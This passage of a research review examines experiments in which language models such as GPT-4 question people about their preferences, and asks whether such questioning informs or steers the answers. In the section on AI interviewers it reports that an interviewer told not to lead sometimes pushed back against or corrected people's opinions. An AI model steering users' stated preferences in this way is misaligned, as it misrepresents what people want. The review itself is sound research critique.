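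Conrad and Schober warn against extending their results to opinion questions. Words such as "often" or "approve" are as open to interpretation as "bedroom", but an interviewer may not be able to explain them without influencing the answer.

Many questions about preferences include facts that the questioner can explain. In the kidney comparisons, one feature was the number of drinks per day before diagnosis. A participant might wonder whether the patient still drinks, and the researchers could answer by explaining what the feature covers. Correcting a wrong assumption would make the participant's answer more accurate without telling them how much drinking should matter.

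It would be different if the interviewer volunteered that heavy drinking can damage a person's health. The statement is true and relevant, but it draws attention to drinking and suggests a reason to count it against the patient. A participant who is still forming a preference may give drinking more weight just because the interviewer mentioned it, so an accurate explanation can still change the preference it was supposed to help the person express.

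Volunteering explanations was the most effective method in the factual surveys because interviewers knew the official definition and could guess where people would go wrong. It is also the riskiest method for preferences, because a language model has to guess which considerations the person has overlooked, and each one it mentions may influence the answer. Explaining only on request limits that risk, but in the laboratory it improved accuracy only about half as much.

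As a compromise, the model could volunteer facts about the options, such as whether a price includes delivery, and let the person decide how much they matter. If the person uses a vague word, the model can ask what they mean and offer several possible readings. An assistant such as OPEN, which chooses what to ask about as well as how to word it, would need to do this without making any one feature seem more important.

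An experimenter could test part of this with invented values, as in the delivery game, by checking whether explanations help people apply a scale they have learned. To study people's own preferences, the experimenter could give different groups equally accurate explanations that mention different facts. If the groups then chose differently, their choices alone would not show whether at least one explanation had done more than clarify the question or the groups had needed different facts to understand it.

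## Experiments in which a language model asks about preferences

The survey interviewers explained questions that others had written. A language model can also write the questions, and two studies had GPT-4 do this with several hundred people. Li and colleagues let GPT-4 decide what to ask, while Handa and colleagues had a statistical program choose each comparison and GPT-4 put it into words. Both results are early, since GPT-4 dates from 2023 and much stronger models have replaced it. Both studies measured how well software predicted people's later choices, and those predictions can improve without anyone answering more accurately.

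### Five minutes with GPT-4

Li and colleagues call their method generative active task elicitation, or GATE. They give GPT-4 a description of the topic, the conversation so far and an instruction to produce the most informative next question. They also tell it to keep the question "bite-sized" and free of unexplained jargon. GPT-4 chooses the question without calculating expected information gain.

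Li and colleagues tried three kinds of question. GPT-4 asked some people open-ended questions, such as what hobbies they enjoy and why. It asked others yes-or-no questions, such as whether they like articles about health and wellness. For the third kind, it invented examples for people to judge, such as an article about fusion cuisine. The researchers had also tried letting people chat freely with the model, but it repeated itself or lost track of the task.

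Each of the 388 participants spent up to five minutes on one topic, using one method. The topics were which online articles they would read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, and what a valid email address looks like. Some participants wrote a paragraph about their preferences instead of answering questions. For the article topic, two more groups judged real articles that the software picked from a collection of 160,000, at random for one group and from 15 clusters in turn for the other. Each group had between 19 and 31 people.

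Each participant then judged 16 articles, 28 situations involving bread or 54 email addresses as test cases. GPT-4 read what each person had written and estimated the probability that they would say yes to each case. The score was the increase in the probability it gave to the person's actual answer, compared with its estimate before it read anything about them. People disagreed enough for this to be a real test, with an average uncertainty of 0.77 bits per answer, about the same as for a question that splits people 77 to 23.

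The main score was the area under a curve of improvement over time, so it also rewarded speed. Suppose two methods both raise the probability by 0.10 over five minutes, but one gets there in the first minute and then stops improving, while the other climbs steadily. The first scores 0.45 and the second 0.25.

### Where the questions helped

In the version published in 2025 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, open-ended questions did better than every comparison method for articles and email addresses, but only matched the written paragraphs for the bread question. Li and colleagues found statistically significant advantages for GATE over the comparison methods in the first two topics but not the third.

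In the 2023 preprint, Li and colleagues also reported that GPT-4's questions beat written paragraphs in 6 of 10 settings on the final score and in 7 of 10 on the time-based score. Two equally good methods would each win about five, so these tallies alone are weak evidence. The ICLR version omits them. It adds that GATE's scores rose quickly and then levelled off, and that its lead after the full five minutes was not always significant. Part of the measured advantage therefore comes from GPT-4 learning people's preferences faster, rather than learning more about them by the end.

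Another weakness of the email result is that the written paragraphs were easy to beat, because they made GPT-4's predictions slightly worse than no information did. On this topic, only the invented examples gave a significant improvement over no information.

People generally rated answering the questions as no more mentally demanding than writing a paragraph, and often less so, especially when they only had to say yes or no or judge an example. The two groups answered slightly different rating questions, since those who wrote a paragraph were asked about "writing your answer" and the others about "interacting with the chatbot".

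The ratings also show how much people leave out of their descriptions when nobody asks them questions. People who wrote a paragraph about their taste in articles initially rated it 5.3 out of 7 for how well it covered their preferences, then lowered the rating to 3.9 after seeing the test articles. For the bread question, the rating fell from 5.4 to 4.8. GPT-4's questions raised issues that people had not considered, more so for bread and email addresses than for articles. This supports the idea that a language model can help by finding relevant features that people overlook, though they may still answer questions about those features carelessly.

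Participants could also look back at their earlier answers while judging the test cases. Li and colleagues told them not to follow those answers if they now felt differently, but could not check whether they obeyed. Someone who had told the chatbot that they never read about sport might reject a basketball article that interested them, to stay consistent. GPT-4 would then correctly predict a choice that misstated what the person wanted to read.

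### One answer, two predictions

Li and colleagues later had a newer model, GPT-4o, make the predictions from the same transcripts. Open-ended questions still significantly outperformed all the comparison methods for articles, but they now lagged behind for email addresses. Because the answers were the same, the whole change came from how the two models interpreted them.

In one transcript, GPT-4 asked whether an email address should contain at least one period after the @ symbol. The participant said no, and later accepted user@domain.edu, which contains one. GPT-4 correctly predicted that the participant would accept this address, but GPT-4o predicted a rejection.

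Li and colleagues treat the first answer as noise that misled GPT-4o, but the two answers are compatible. A person who thinks the period is optional would say no to the question and still accept an address that has one. The participant may have been careless, or may have answered accurately and been misread. Asking whether software should accept "user@domain", with no period after the @, would have removed the ambiguity for both the person and the model.

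Clear questions can also waste a person's time. Li and colleagues repeated part of the study with Mixtral, an openly available model, which did about as well overall as GPT-4 but tended to keep asking about whatever a person mentioned first. One participant said they loved post-apocalyptic fiction and got more than ten questions about it. When they asked to talk about running instead, Mixtral asked whether they had read about running as a way to build resilience in post-apocalyptic scenarios.

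### How OPEN chooses its questions

Handa and colleagues argue that language models can identify which features might matter to a person but are poor at keeping track of what the person's answers have shown. They therefore built OPEN, which leaves the tracking to a statistical program.

The program starts with many candidate readers, each with a weight for each of the ten features that GPT-4 listed and ranked. A positive weight means the reader likes the topic, and a negative weight means they avoid it. The weights vary most for the features at the top of GPT-4's list, on the assumption that those features divide readers the most.

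With two features per option, there are 45 options and 990 pairs for the program to choose from. After each answer, it updates its estimates with β fixed at 1.

For example, suppose the reader is choosing between an article on science and food and an article on politics and sport. One candidate reader has weights of 1 for science, 0.2 for food, −0.5 for politics and 0.4 for sport. The first article is worth 1.2 to this candidate and the second −0.1, so the candidate would pick the first with probability σ(1.3), or 79%. Another candidate has the science and politics weights swapped, and would pick the first article only 15% of the time. If the real reader picks the first article, the first candidate becomes about five times as plausible relative to the second. The program then draws a new set of candidates that resemble the more plausible ones and looks for the next question.

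To predict a choice between two real articles, GPT-4 scores each article on the ten features, and the program calculates which one the reader probably values more.

Handa and colleagues tested this on 15 pairs of *New York Times* articles. Participants answered questions for five minutes and then chose between the articles in each pair based on the headline and opening lines. Each condition had 39 to 48 participants. The score was again the area under a curve, which this time showed the improvement in the share of choices the software predicted correctly.

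The program made better predictions from OPEN's comparisons than from comparisons that GPT-4 chose without it. When GPT-4 made the predictions, open-ended questions worked much better than comparisons. But the best predictions were those the program made from OPEN's comparisons.

Participants who answered open-ended questions complained that the chatbot repeated itself and ignored much of what they wrote, "as though it had its own 'agenda'". The transcripts support these complaints. One participant who answered comparisons written by GPT-4 thought it should have asked them to compare the options they had chosen earlier, which is roughly what a program that tracks weights does.

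In this study, a real gain in accuracy of less than about 5 percentage points would be hard to distinguish from chance. If software predicts about 65% of choices correctly, the difference in accuracy between two groups of 40 people with 15 choices each has a standard error of at least 2.8 points.

### Ordinary questions against feature lists

One comparison in the OPEN study comes close to testing whether wording helps people answer. The predictions were significantly worse for the 39 people who got raw lists of ones and zeros instead of ordinary questions. Handa and colleagues conclude that these people specified their preferences less accurately, and that natural wording is essential.

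The conclusion is plausible because the same program chose the comparisons and made the predictions in both groups. The difference must therefore have come from what people answered or how many questions they got through, not from better interpretation by the software. One participant in the feature-list group wrote, "I was thoroughly confused, however I think I figured it out and clicked accordingly."

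But the lists are a weak comparison, since no designer would show them to ordinary readers. A short script could turn them into "Would you prefer an article about science and food, or one about politics and sport?" without a language model. In their published prompt for this step, Handa and colleagues already supply a sentence like this, with gaps for the features, and ask GPT-4 only to write the example articles. GPT-4's main contribution may therefore have been the examples.

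Every ordinary question came with those examples, but the lists had none, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the examples from that of the wording. Each example had a title and a one-sentence description, much like the real articles in the test, and practice on similar material may have made the answers more relevant to the test. The examples may also have changed what people were answering. For instance, a reader offered an invented article on the chemistry of sourdough might choose it because they bake, and the program would credit both science and food.

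Speed is another possible explanation. Decoding a list takes time, and the score depends on how much the software has learned at each point in the five minutes. If an ordinary question takes 15 seconds and a list takes 30, people given lists will have answered half as many questions at any point, so their score would be lower even if every answer were correct.

People rated every method about equally mentally demanding, including the lists of ones and zeros, which one would expect to be harder because they had to be decoded. This does not show that the methods took equal effort, since each person rated only the version they had seen and had nothing to compare it with. Some may have given up on decoding and clicked at random, which takes little effort.

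The test therefore shows that people need a question they can understand, but not that a language model's wording is better than a fixed sentence.

### People's own rankings

Handa and colleagues also asked participants to rank the ten features by importance, and tried to predict their choices from these rankings. The rankings did poorly compared with the weights OPEN had learned, and the researchers conclude that people's own rankings are not a good indicator of their preferences.

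Part of the problem is that a ranking doesn't show how much more one topic matters than another. Suppose a reader cares only about science and ranks the other nine topics in no particular order. On an evenly spaced scale, science gets 10 points, the next topic 9, and so on down to 1. An article on the second and third topics scores 17, and one on science and the last topic scores 11. The ranking therefore predicts that the reader will choose the first article, but they would choose the second. A ranking also can't show that someone dislikes a topic.

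Handa and colleagues tried a second scale on which the points fell more steeply, but any fixed scale will suit some readers and not others. They also reduced OPEN's learned weights to a ranking, which made its predictions worse too. The poor result therefore suggests that software should ask people to make trade-offs instead of asking which topics matter most, but it doesn't show that people lack insight into what they like.

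### Interviews with newer models

Several later systems build on these two studies, but their developers tested them on language models playing the part of users. *BED-LLM* (2025) uses expected information gain to choose questions about films. *TO-GATE* (2025) trains a model to ask more effective clarifying questions.

Two studies from 2026 did question real people, and at greater length than GATE or OPEN. In *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You*, Su, Liu and Hu (2026) had DeepSeek models interview 46 people for about an hour. Each person answered ten broad questions about their life and character, then three to five more that the model tailored to their answers. They then made choices in 25 dilemmas with no correct answer, and GPT-5 tried to predict those choices.

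| Information used for the prediction | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Most common answer among the other participants | 40.7% |
| Nothing about the person | 39.2% |
| Ten broad questions | 39.5% |
| Ten broad questions and tailored follow-ups | 40.0% |
| The interviewer's summary | 38.8% |

Neither the interviews nor tailoring the follow-up questions made a reliable difference. Among 26 people who also answered four fixed follow-up questions, GPT-5 correctly predicted 40.2% of choices from the tailored follow-ups and 39.4% from the fixed ones. The comparison is slightly uneven, because people gave shorter answers to the fixed questions and answered them after the dilemmas. Su and colleagues also cite a preregistered study by Deng, Liu and colleagues in which models predicted marketing ratings no better from adaptive AI interviews than from ordinary questionnaires.

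To find out why, Su and colleagues had another language model, Claude Opus 5.5, examine 453 wrong predictions. In 85% of them it found nothing in the interview that favoured the person's actual choice over the alternatives. People had described their values and fears, but rarely how they would decide in situations like the one being predicted. Someone may say that honesty matters to them without revealing whether they would report a friend who cheated. The follow-ups did help GPT-5 guess people's self-reported Myers-Briggs type, a popular way of sorting personalities into 16 categories. With two guesses per person, it was right for 54% of people instead of 33%.

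GATE's questions more closely resembled its test, since people discussed stealing bread and then judged cases of it. Even so, the questions predicted those judgments no better than a paragraph people wrote themselves. Su and colleagues recommend asking about short scenarios that resemble the decisions to be predicted. They do not report how often people would answer the dilemmas the same way twice, so unstable choices may explain part of the failure.

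The second study had a more favorable result. In *AI Outperforms Humans in Personalized Image Aesthetics Assessment* (Abe, Daikoku and Kuniyoshi, 2026), 30 people rated 300 photographs from 1 to 5, and a language model interviewed them about their tastes. The researchers trained software on the interviews and 255 of each person's ratings. Its predictions for the other 45 photographs were off by 0.549 points on average. When the participants rated those photographs again more than two weeks later, their new ratings were further from their original ones than the software's predictions were.

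Abe and colleagues suggest that AI may capture a person's taste at a given moment better than that person's future self. But random error alone could produce the same result, as in the retest of chatbot replies. If the errors in people's ratings are independent and follow a bell curve, the average difference between two ratings by the same person is √2, or about 1.4, times the average error of software that always predicts the person's usual score.

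The interview did little to improve the result. Software trained only on the photographs and ratings was off by 0.561 points, and it also came closer than people's own second ratings did. Adding the interview and the features that language models found in the photographs reduced the error by 2.3%. For the 59 ratings of 5, the reduction averaged 21%.

None of this made anyone's ratings more accurate. The software could average over 255 earlier judgements, but the person's ratings varied as much as before when they looked at a photograph again.

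### Where a better prediction comes from

A prediction can improve for several reasons, and each experiment leaves different ones open.

| Comparison | Kept the same | Possible reasons for a better prediction |
|---|---|---|
| GATE: questions or a written paragraph | Predictor; time limit | Wider coverage; more accurate answers; text that is easier to interpret |
| OPEN: program or GPT-4 as predictor | Questions and answers | Better interpretation only |
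| OPEN: program or GPT-4 choosing comparisons | Predictor; two options with example articles | More informative comparisons; more accurate answers |
| OPEN: ordinary question or feature list | Predictor; rule for choosing comparisons | More answers; more accurate answers; help from the examples |
| One-hour interview: tailored or fixed follow-ups | People; predictor; broad questions | None needed, since there was no reliable difference |

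Only the second comparison has a single explanation, which is unrelated to how well people answer. The fourth provides the most evidence about how well people answer, but even there the questions soon differ, because OPEN chooses each question based on earlier answers and one confused answer changes what it asks next.

People may also answer more accurately in an experiment that finds no improvement in prediction. In the one-hour interviews, for example, they might have answered every question about their childhood and values more accurately, and GPT-5 would still have had little information on which to base its predictions.

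### Asking the same question in two wordings

A direct test would keep the options fixed and change only the wording. Half of the comparisons would use a plain sentence written in advance, and the other half would use wording that a language model tailored to the person. A week later, people would answer the same comparisons again, hidden among new ones as in the kidney study by Keswani and colleagues. Some of the repeated comparisons would keep their original wording, and the rest would switch to the other kind.

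The switch matters because a leading wording can produce answers as repeatable as those from a better wording. Suppose the plain wording gets an accurate answer 80% of the time. In one case, the tailored wording raises this to 85%. In the other, half the people prefer the second option, but the tailored wording pushes everyone towards the first (b = 2 in the extended noisy-choice formula) without changing their reliability.

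| Result | Clearer wording | Leading wording |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer, plain wording both times | 68% | 68% |
| Same answer, tailored wording both times | 74.5% | 74% |
| Same answer, one of each | 71% | 60% |
| Accurate answers, tailored wording | 85% | 66% |

An ordinary retest would favour both tailored wordings over the plain one by almost the same margin, so it would not show which of them is leading. The experimenter could detect the leading one by having people switch between wordings, or by comparing how many people choose each option under the two wordings, since pushing people toward one option changes the totals.

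At the rate calculated earlier, detecting a rise from 80% to 85% takes about 750 repeated comparisons per wording. That could be 75 people with 20 comparisons each, though the experimenter would need more if answers from the same person tend to be correlated.

The plain sentence should be well written, so that the language model is compared with a competent question writer and not with a list of ones and zeros. Example articles should go in a separate condition. The experimenter could also screen the model's questions in advance. *Is That Clear?* (2026), which tests how clarifying questions affect people's use of an assistant, had GPT-5 write three candidate questions for each of 18 small decisions and used only the ones that passed screening.

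Another group could receive wordings that the model had tailored to somebody else. If these worked equally well, the benefit would come from good writing rather than from knowing the person. *Elicitive User Interfaces* (2026) gives some reason to expect that the person matters. People's responses to software that asked about their preferences varied more from user to user than from task to task, and users began to develop preferences about how they wanted to be asked. The follow-up on this had only three participants, who used the software in at least six sessions over three days.

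Researchers who use simulated respondents have noticed the same gap. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* proposes giving people the queries it used with language models, to find out which way of constructing the queries better recovers the values people state.

An experiment could measure accuracy, and not just agreement, by having some participants answer on behalf of a known set of values, as in the delivery game. The rest would answer for themselves, and they would need a control group that answers the final comparisons without being questioned first. Li and colleagues ran a similar check and found no overall shift in people's answers, but individual answers may have shifted in opposite directions and cancelled out.

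## Experiments on whether being questioned changes the answer

An interview can change the preference it is supposed to measure. Suppose a person looking for a flat tells an assistant that they want a short commute, and the assistant asks how they feel about street noise. The question may remind them that they are about to start working nights, which matters a great deal here. They may also take it as a hint that sensible people avoid busy streets. They may be too tired to think properly after twenty more questions comparing flats, or forget to check the lease after discussing noise at length.

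Questioning can therefore remind people, lead them, tire them or distract them. Any of these could change a person's answer over the course of an interview, but only reminding clearly helps them say what they want. A single question can have more than one of these effects, as the question about noise does.

### A check for shifted answers in the GATE study

Li and colleagues checked whether being questioned changed people's answers in their GATE study, because they were concerned that software can shift people's behaviour in ways that make it easier to predict. For each test case, they compared the share of people who said yes after answering GPT-4's questions with the share who said yes after writing a paragraph about their preferences. The two shares were close, and the researchers concluded that the questions had not shifted people's preferences.

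The plot suggests that a large shift in one direction is unlikely, but a smaller one could easily have been missed. Each method had only about 25 people per topic. Suppose 50% of the 25 people who wrote a paragraph would accept a particular email address, and GPT-4's questions raised this to 65% among the 75 people it questioned. Comparing the two groups would detect that difference only about one time in four. A shift that affected every test case would be easier to detect, because each person judged many of them.

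Changes in opposite directions can also cancel out in an average. If the questions led five of 25 people to accept stealing bread in some situation and five others to reject it, the share who said yes would stay the same, although 40% of the group had changed their answer. Nobody judged the test cases before the questioning, so the study could not detect such changes.

The comparison group had just written down their preferences, so they had also spent time thinking about them. Thinking about the topic could have changed people's answers in both groups. The check compares GPT-4's questions with another way of prompting reflection, so it doesn't show how people would have answered with no preparation.

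### Interviews before and after an opinion question

Austin, Hohe and colleagues ran a much larger experiment that included people who were not interviewed, described in *An Experimental Comparison of AI-Enabled Semi-Structured Interviews and Fixed Surveys*, a preliminary draft dated June 2025. In December 2024, 2,243 people took a survey about whether the United States should let undocumented immigrants stay legally if they meet certain requirements, and whether it should raise tariffs.

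They randomly assigned people to five groups:

- One group only rated the two policies on seven-point scales.
- Another rated each policy and then answered a fixed question, "Why do you hold this position on this issue?"
- A third rated each policy and then discussed it with an AI interviewer.
- A fourth discussed each policy with the AI interviewer before rating it.
- A fifth had the discussions without rating the policies at that stage.

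Participants then answered questions about personality and politics before rating the same two policies again. Austin and colleagues could therefore study both how an interview affects a first answer and whether it changes an answer someone has already given.

People who talked to the AI first were more favourable to letting immigrants stay, by 0.35 points on the seven-point scale (uncertainty interval 0.13 to 0.57). There was no such shift for tariffs. It is hard to tell whether the interview caused the shift on immigration, because these people also began with an open question about the policy and read in the rating question that they had now "thought it through".

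The next table shows what happened when people gave their ratings first and explained them afterwards. The figures are differences from the group that only rated the policies. A positive shift away from the middle means people moved towards the ends of the scale, for instance from "agree" to "strongly agree".

| Change between the two ratings | After the fixed question | After the AI interview |
|---|---|---|
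| Immigration: people who changed their rating | +6 percentage points | +13 percentage points |
| Tariffs: people who changed their rating | +3 points (could be zero) | +8 points |
| Immigration: average shift away from the middle | 0.057 (could be zero) | 0.064 |
| Tariffs: average shift away from the middle | 0.024 (could be zero) | 0.045 |

The AI interview made more people change their ratings than the fixed question did. The shift towards the extremes was small. On immigration, it was equivalent to about six people in every hundred moving one step towards an extreme. The fixed question produced a similar estimate on that issue, so having to justify an answer may explain much of the shift, whether or not an AI asks for it. Leaving out people who failed an attention check made little difference to the results.

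A more extreme answer could be either more or less accurate. Someone may pick "somewhat agree" because they haven't thought about a policy, then find that they have several reasons to support it and none to oppose it. But a person who must defend an answer may look only for reasons that support it. Austin and colleagues raise both possibilities, and the ratings are consistent with either.

### More reasons, and different ones

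The AI interviewer could ask up to three follow-up questions about each policy. People wrote more than twice as many words with the interviewer as with the fixed question, and on average they gave 0.75 more reasons on immigration and 0.63 more on tariffs.

This fits the idea that questions remind people of things they had forgotten. But people may have had the extra reasons in mind all along and mentioned them only because the interviewer kept asking. To find out which, a researcher could show people a list of reasons after they had rated a policy and ask which ones they had considered, although they might not remember accurately.

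The timing of the interview also affected which reasons people gave. Supporters of tariffs mentioned domestic production more often if they had rated the policy first, and protecting jobs more often if the interview came first. Austin and colleagues found such differences for about nine of the 41 reasons they compared (22%), while chance alone would produce about two. Two interviews on the same subject could therefore lead a person to construct a preference from different reasons.

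Austin and colleagues had told the AI interviewer not to ask leading questions. They used a language model to review the transcripts, and it flagged the interviewer for correcting people in about 6% of interviews and pushing back against their opinions in about 5%. They think even these figures are too high, because many of the flagged challenges were requests for examples, elaborations of a position the person might hold, or extra details about the topic. But an elaboration or a new detail can influence someone without contradicting them, for example by strengthening a half-formed argument.

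The interviewer broke its instructions in about half of the interviews, nearly always by asking two things at once. Only a little over 60% of people answered both parts of these questions. Such questions lose information, but they don't obviously push people towards a particular opinion.

Only four participants complained of bias or pushback. In a separate study, *AI Conversational Interviewing* (2026), respondents on average rated an AI interviewer's impartiality above the midpoint of the scale. These impressions are a poor test of whether the interviewers influenced people, because people can be influenced without noticing.

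There was little sign in the experiment that the interviews tired people. Although the median time was 14.5 minutes in the group that talked to the AI first, compared with under 7 minutes in the group that only rated the policies, satisfaction was only about 0.06 points lower on a seven-point scale in the groups with an AI interview. However, people can enjoy a conversation and still give less thought to the questions that follow it.

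### Which answer is the true one

A person may answer "somewhat agree" before an interview and "agree" to the same question after it. Austin and colleagues say researchers have no clear way to decide which answer reflects the person's "true" attitude.

The political scientist John Zaller describes survey answers much as psychologists describe constructed preferences. According to Zaller, people answer using the considerations that are most recent and easiest to recall. On this account, there is no special reason to treat the quick answer as the original one, since a news story the person saw that morning could have shaped it just as an interview could.

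Whether the quick answer or the considered one is more useful depends partly on how it will be used. A pollster who wants to know how people will react to a policy they rarely think about may learn more from the quick answer. An assistant choosing a flat that someone will live in for years has more reason to use the answer they gave after thinking about it, as long as the assistant didn't steer them towards it.

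It would also help to know whether the second answer lasts. Austin and colleagues repeated the ratings within the same survey, so the interview was still fresh in people's minds. If the ratings returned to their original values a month later, the interview might have changed only what people were thinking about that day.

### Decisions after a demanding conversation

A conversation could also affect a later decision about something it never mentioned. In *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings*, Pilli and Nallur (2026) had a chatbot ask people about their preferences in one area, such as music, and then asked them to make a decision about something else.

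In the simple version, the chatbot asked yes-or-no questions, such as whether the person liked pop music. In the demanding version, it described musicians by comparing them with one another, saying, for example, that the third artist played as many shows as the second for half the pay of the first. People had to say which artist they preferred and why. The chatbot then told them to remember the details of the fourth artist for later. People rated this version much more mentally demanding than the simple one.

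The results cover 1,648 people, each of whom then faced one of six decisions that psychologists and economists use to study bias. Three of these decisions tested framing effects, in which people choose differently when the same options are described differently. The next table gives Pilli and Nallur's results as the percentage of people who would choose an option under one description if 50% chose it under the other.

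| Decision | What the description changed | After the simple dialogue | After the demanding dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two plans, one riskier | How it presented the outcomes | 60% | 83% |
| Public transport or car | Whether it mentioned sustainability | 61% | 77% |
| Restaurants | Distance in miles or in minutes | 64% | 57% |

Pilli and Nallur conclude that the demanding dialogue significantly strengthened the first two framing effects. But their margins of error are about half as wide as expected for groups of roughly 44 people. The standard formula gives p-values of about 0.08 and 0.26 for the increases, so neither is statistically significant on its own. Their companion paper, *Emulating Aggregate Human Choice Behavior and Biases with GPT Conversational Agents* (2026), covers the 1,100 people who faced the other three decisions and reports margins about twice as wide as the first paper's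 for the same data.

These three decisions tested status quo bias, the tendency to keep an existing arrangement. In one, people divided a road-safety budget. After the simple dialogue, 51% chose a 60–40 split when it was the current budget, and 14% chose it when it meant a change. After the demanding dialogue, the figures were 47% and 16%. People also favoured the status quo when choosing between two academic jobs, but not when choosing an investment. The demanding dialogue made no clear difference to the bias in any of the three decisions.

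Even the framing results are weak evidence about tiredness, because people were still trying to remember the fourth artist when they made their decision, which kept their minds busy whether or not they were tired. The task also differs from using most assistants, which don't ask users to memorise figures. The experiment had no group that skipped the dialogue, so it can't show whether a few simple questions affect a later decision.

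The transport decision shows how hard it can be to tell a bias from a reminder. Miles and minutes can describe the same journey, but a sentence about sustainability gives people a reason to take public transport. If that sentence has more effect on people whose minds are busy, it may be because they are easier to lead. They may also be less likely to think of the environment unaided, in which case the sentence reminds them of something they care about.

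### What people overlook after an assistant has asked

Clarifying questions can affect how carefully people read the recommendation that follows. In *Is That Clear?*, 180 people worked through everyday decisions with an assistant, such as buying a smart lock or renting an apartment. Half received a recommendation straight away, and the other half answered two clarifying questions first.

Each decision had three parts, and each part combined a firm requirement with a matter of taste. For the smart lock, one part required installation within a week, and the matter of taste was whether to install it oneself or have someone else do it. The assistant asked about taste in two of the three parts, and its recommendation followed the answers.

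Each person saw one recommendation that met every requirement and two that each broke one requirement. For example, the assistant might suggest a lock that someone could install themselves, as they wanted, but that would take two weeks to arrive. The requirements stayed on the screen, so people could spot the fault by comparing them with the recommendation. The table shows what people did with the faulty recommendations.

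| Response to a faulty recommendation | No questions asked | Fault in a part the assistant asked about | Fault in the part it did not ask about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the whole recommendation | 39% | 60% | 43% |
| Accepted the faulty paragraph | 57% | 72% | 59% |
| Named the fault when requesting changes | 38% | 23% | 37% |
| Later said they had noticed the fault | 50% | 37% | 43% |

People who answered the assistant's questions were significantly more likely to accept a fault, and less likely to name it, in a part the assistant had asked about. In the other parts, they accepted and named faults about as often as people who had answered no questions, so the questions don't seem to have drawn attention away from those parts.

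*Is That Clear?* suggests that answering a question made that part of the decision feel settled. Once the assistant had understood how the person wanted to install the lock, checking the delivery date may have seemed unnecessary. But the parts of the recommendation the assistant had asked about also suited people better, because it followed their answers there and chose at random elsewhere. People may have checked those parts less because they liked them. The experiment can't separate these explanations, but adding a group that answered the questions and then received recommendations that ignored their answers could help.

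It is also unclear whether people noticed fewer faults or accepted more of the faults they noticed. How often they noticed faults did not differ by a statistically significant amount between the parts the assistant asked about and the parts it didn't. The questions also did not significantly change how often people noticed or named faults overall. The researchers explained each fault before people reported whether they had noticed it, so some people may have claimed to have noticed faults they had missed. Among those who said they had noticed a fault, 24% had still accepted the paragraph that contained it.

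The questions improved people's opinion of the assistant. On seven-point scales, people rated its understanding of their needs at 5.4 with the questions and 4.9 without them, and their satisfaction at 5.3 and 4.9. With the questions, they also felt less need to double-check its recommendations and spent 55 seconds reading each one instead of 81. Their general trust in the assistant didn't differ significantly.

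Some of this goodwill was deserved. People who had answered questions asked for changes on grounds of taste in 11% of cases, compared with 19% for those who had not. They also accepted 76% of the faultless recommendations, compared with 61%. But their acceptance of faulty recommendations was higher by almost as much, at 52% compared with 39%. A developer who treated acceptance as proof that an assistant had met people's needs would therefore overestimate how much the questions helped.

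### The case for reflection and the case for influence

Defenders of tailored questioning can argue that a changed answer is often a better one. Someone choosing a flat who remembers their night shifts when questioned has a more accurate view of which flat suits them, and would probably be glad to have been asked. In the GATE study, people said that GPT-4's questions raised issues they hadn't considered. An answer that leaves out something important to the person is inaccurate by their own standards. Leaving people alone isn't neutral either, since what they think of then depends on chance.

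The opposing argument is that an interviewer can bias the answer by choosing what to bring up. A flat has far more features than an assistant can ask about, so even a series of fair, truthful questions can dwell on one option's drawbacks. The person may then sincerely endorse the result because nothing reminded them of the other option's drawbacks. Their endorsement is weak evidence of what they prefer anyway, since many people in Wu's experiment defended choices they hadn't made.

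Both sides can agree that questions bring considerations to mind, but they disagree about how much the answer depends on who chose the questions. A changed answer looks more like the product of reflection than of influence if other fair interviews, with different questions or wording, would have led the same person to it.

In this test, two interviews may lead to different answers simply because one was more complete. Suppose one assistant asks about noise and another about natural light. Only the question about noise reminds the person of their night shifts, so the two interviews lead to different flats, although neither assistant has pushed the person towards one. To check for this, the researcher could show everyone the considerations from both interviews and ask again. If the answers now agree, the earlier difference came from what each interview had left out. If they still differ, the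 interviews may have influenced how much weight people gave to the same considerations.

### Observations that would tell them apart

No single observation would settle the matter, but several together could make one explanation much more likely.

| Observation | Expected from a useful reminder | Expected from a leading interview | Complication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews that cover the same points in different words | Similar answers | Answers that vary with the wording | Interviews by the same model may share a bias |
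| Everyone sees the points from all the interviews | Answers move closer together | Differences remain | People may stick to their earlier answer to seem consistent |
| The same question weeks later, without an interview | The change lasts | The change fades | People can forget a reminder, and persuasion can last |
| People learn what the interview emphasised | They keep the new answer | Some return to the old one | People may endorse an answer that isn't theirs |
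| Satisfaction with the option they received | Higher than without an interview | No higher | People may talk themselves into liking what they have |

Persistence and agreement between interviews are most informative together. For example, a person might still prefer the quieter flat a month later because the assistant described the noisy one so vividly. That explanation would be less likely if people who had a differently worded interview also came to prefer the quieter flat and still did a month later. The wordings should come from different models or from people, because two versions by one model may emphasise the same things.

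Such experiments need far more people than the GATE study had per method. If one interview led 50% of people to choose an option and another led 60% to choose it, a researcher would need about 390 people per interview to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Asking each person before and after the interview would reveal changes in opposite directions that cancel out in the average. However, the first question may make people think or commit them to an answer, so some people should be asked only afterwards.

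Tiredness and distraction need separate controls. A researcher could measure tiredness by giving one group a conversation as long as the interview, on an unrelated topic and with nothing to memorise, and comparing its decisions with those of a group that had no conversation. To measure distraction, the researcher could include important details that the interview never mentions and check how often each group takes them into account.

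## Tests with simulated respondents and AI stand-ins

Comparing two interviews properly would take hundreds of people for each, and changing the questions would mean starting again. Many developers therefore test their questions on simulated respondents, language models that answer in place of people. A simulated respondent is cheap and doesn't get tired. The developer also supplies its preferences, so its answers can be checked against them, whereas real people's preferences come with no answer key.

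A test with simulated respondents can show whether a question is informative when answered well, but not whether people find it easier or answer it better. It may even favour questions that people answer badly. Suppose a film service can ask viewers whether they prefer dry or deadpan humour, which divides them evenly, or whether they like horror films, which 20% do. A simulated respondent that never makes mistakes provides 1 bit of information about humour and 0.72 bits about horror, so the humour question looks better. But if real viewers answer the humour question correctly 60% of the time and the horror question 95% of the time, they provide only 0.03 bits about humour and 0.49 bits about horror.

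Developers can add random errors to the simulated answers, as the robot researchers did, but then they are testing the questions against their own assumption about how people make mistakes.

### Removing and restoring a profile

*Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models* (Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues, 2025) describes a method from Google for training a model to ask better questions. The method is inspired by diffusion models, image generators that learn to turn random noise into a picture by training on pictures with noise added.

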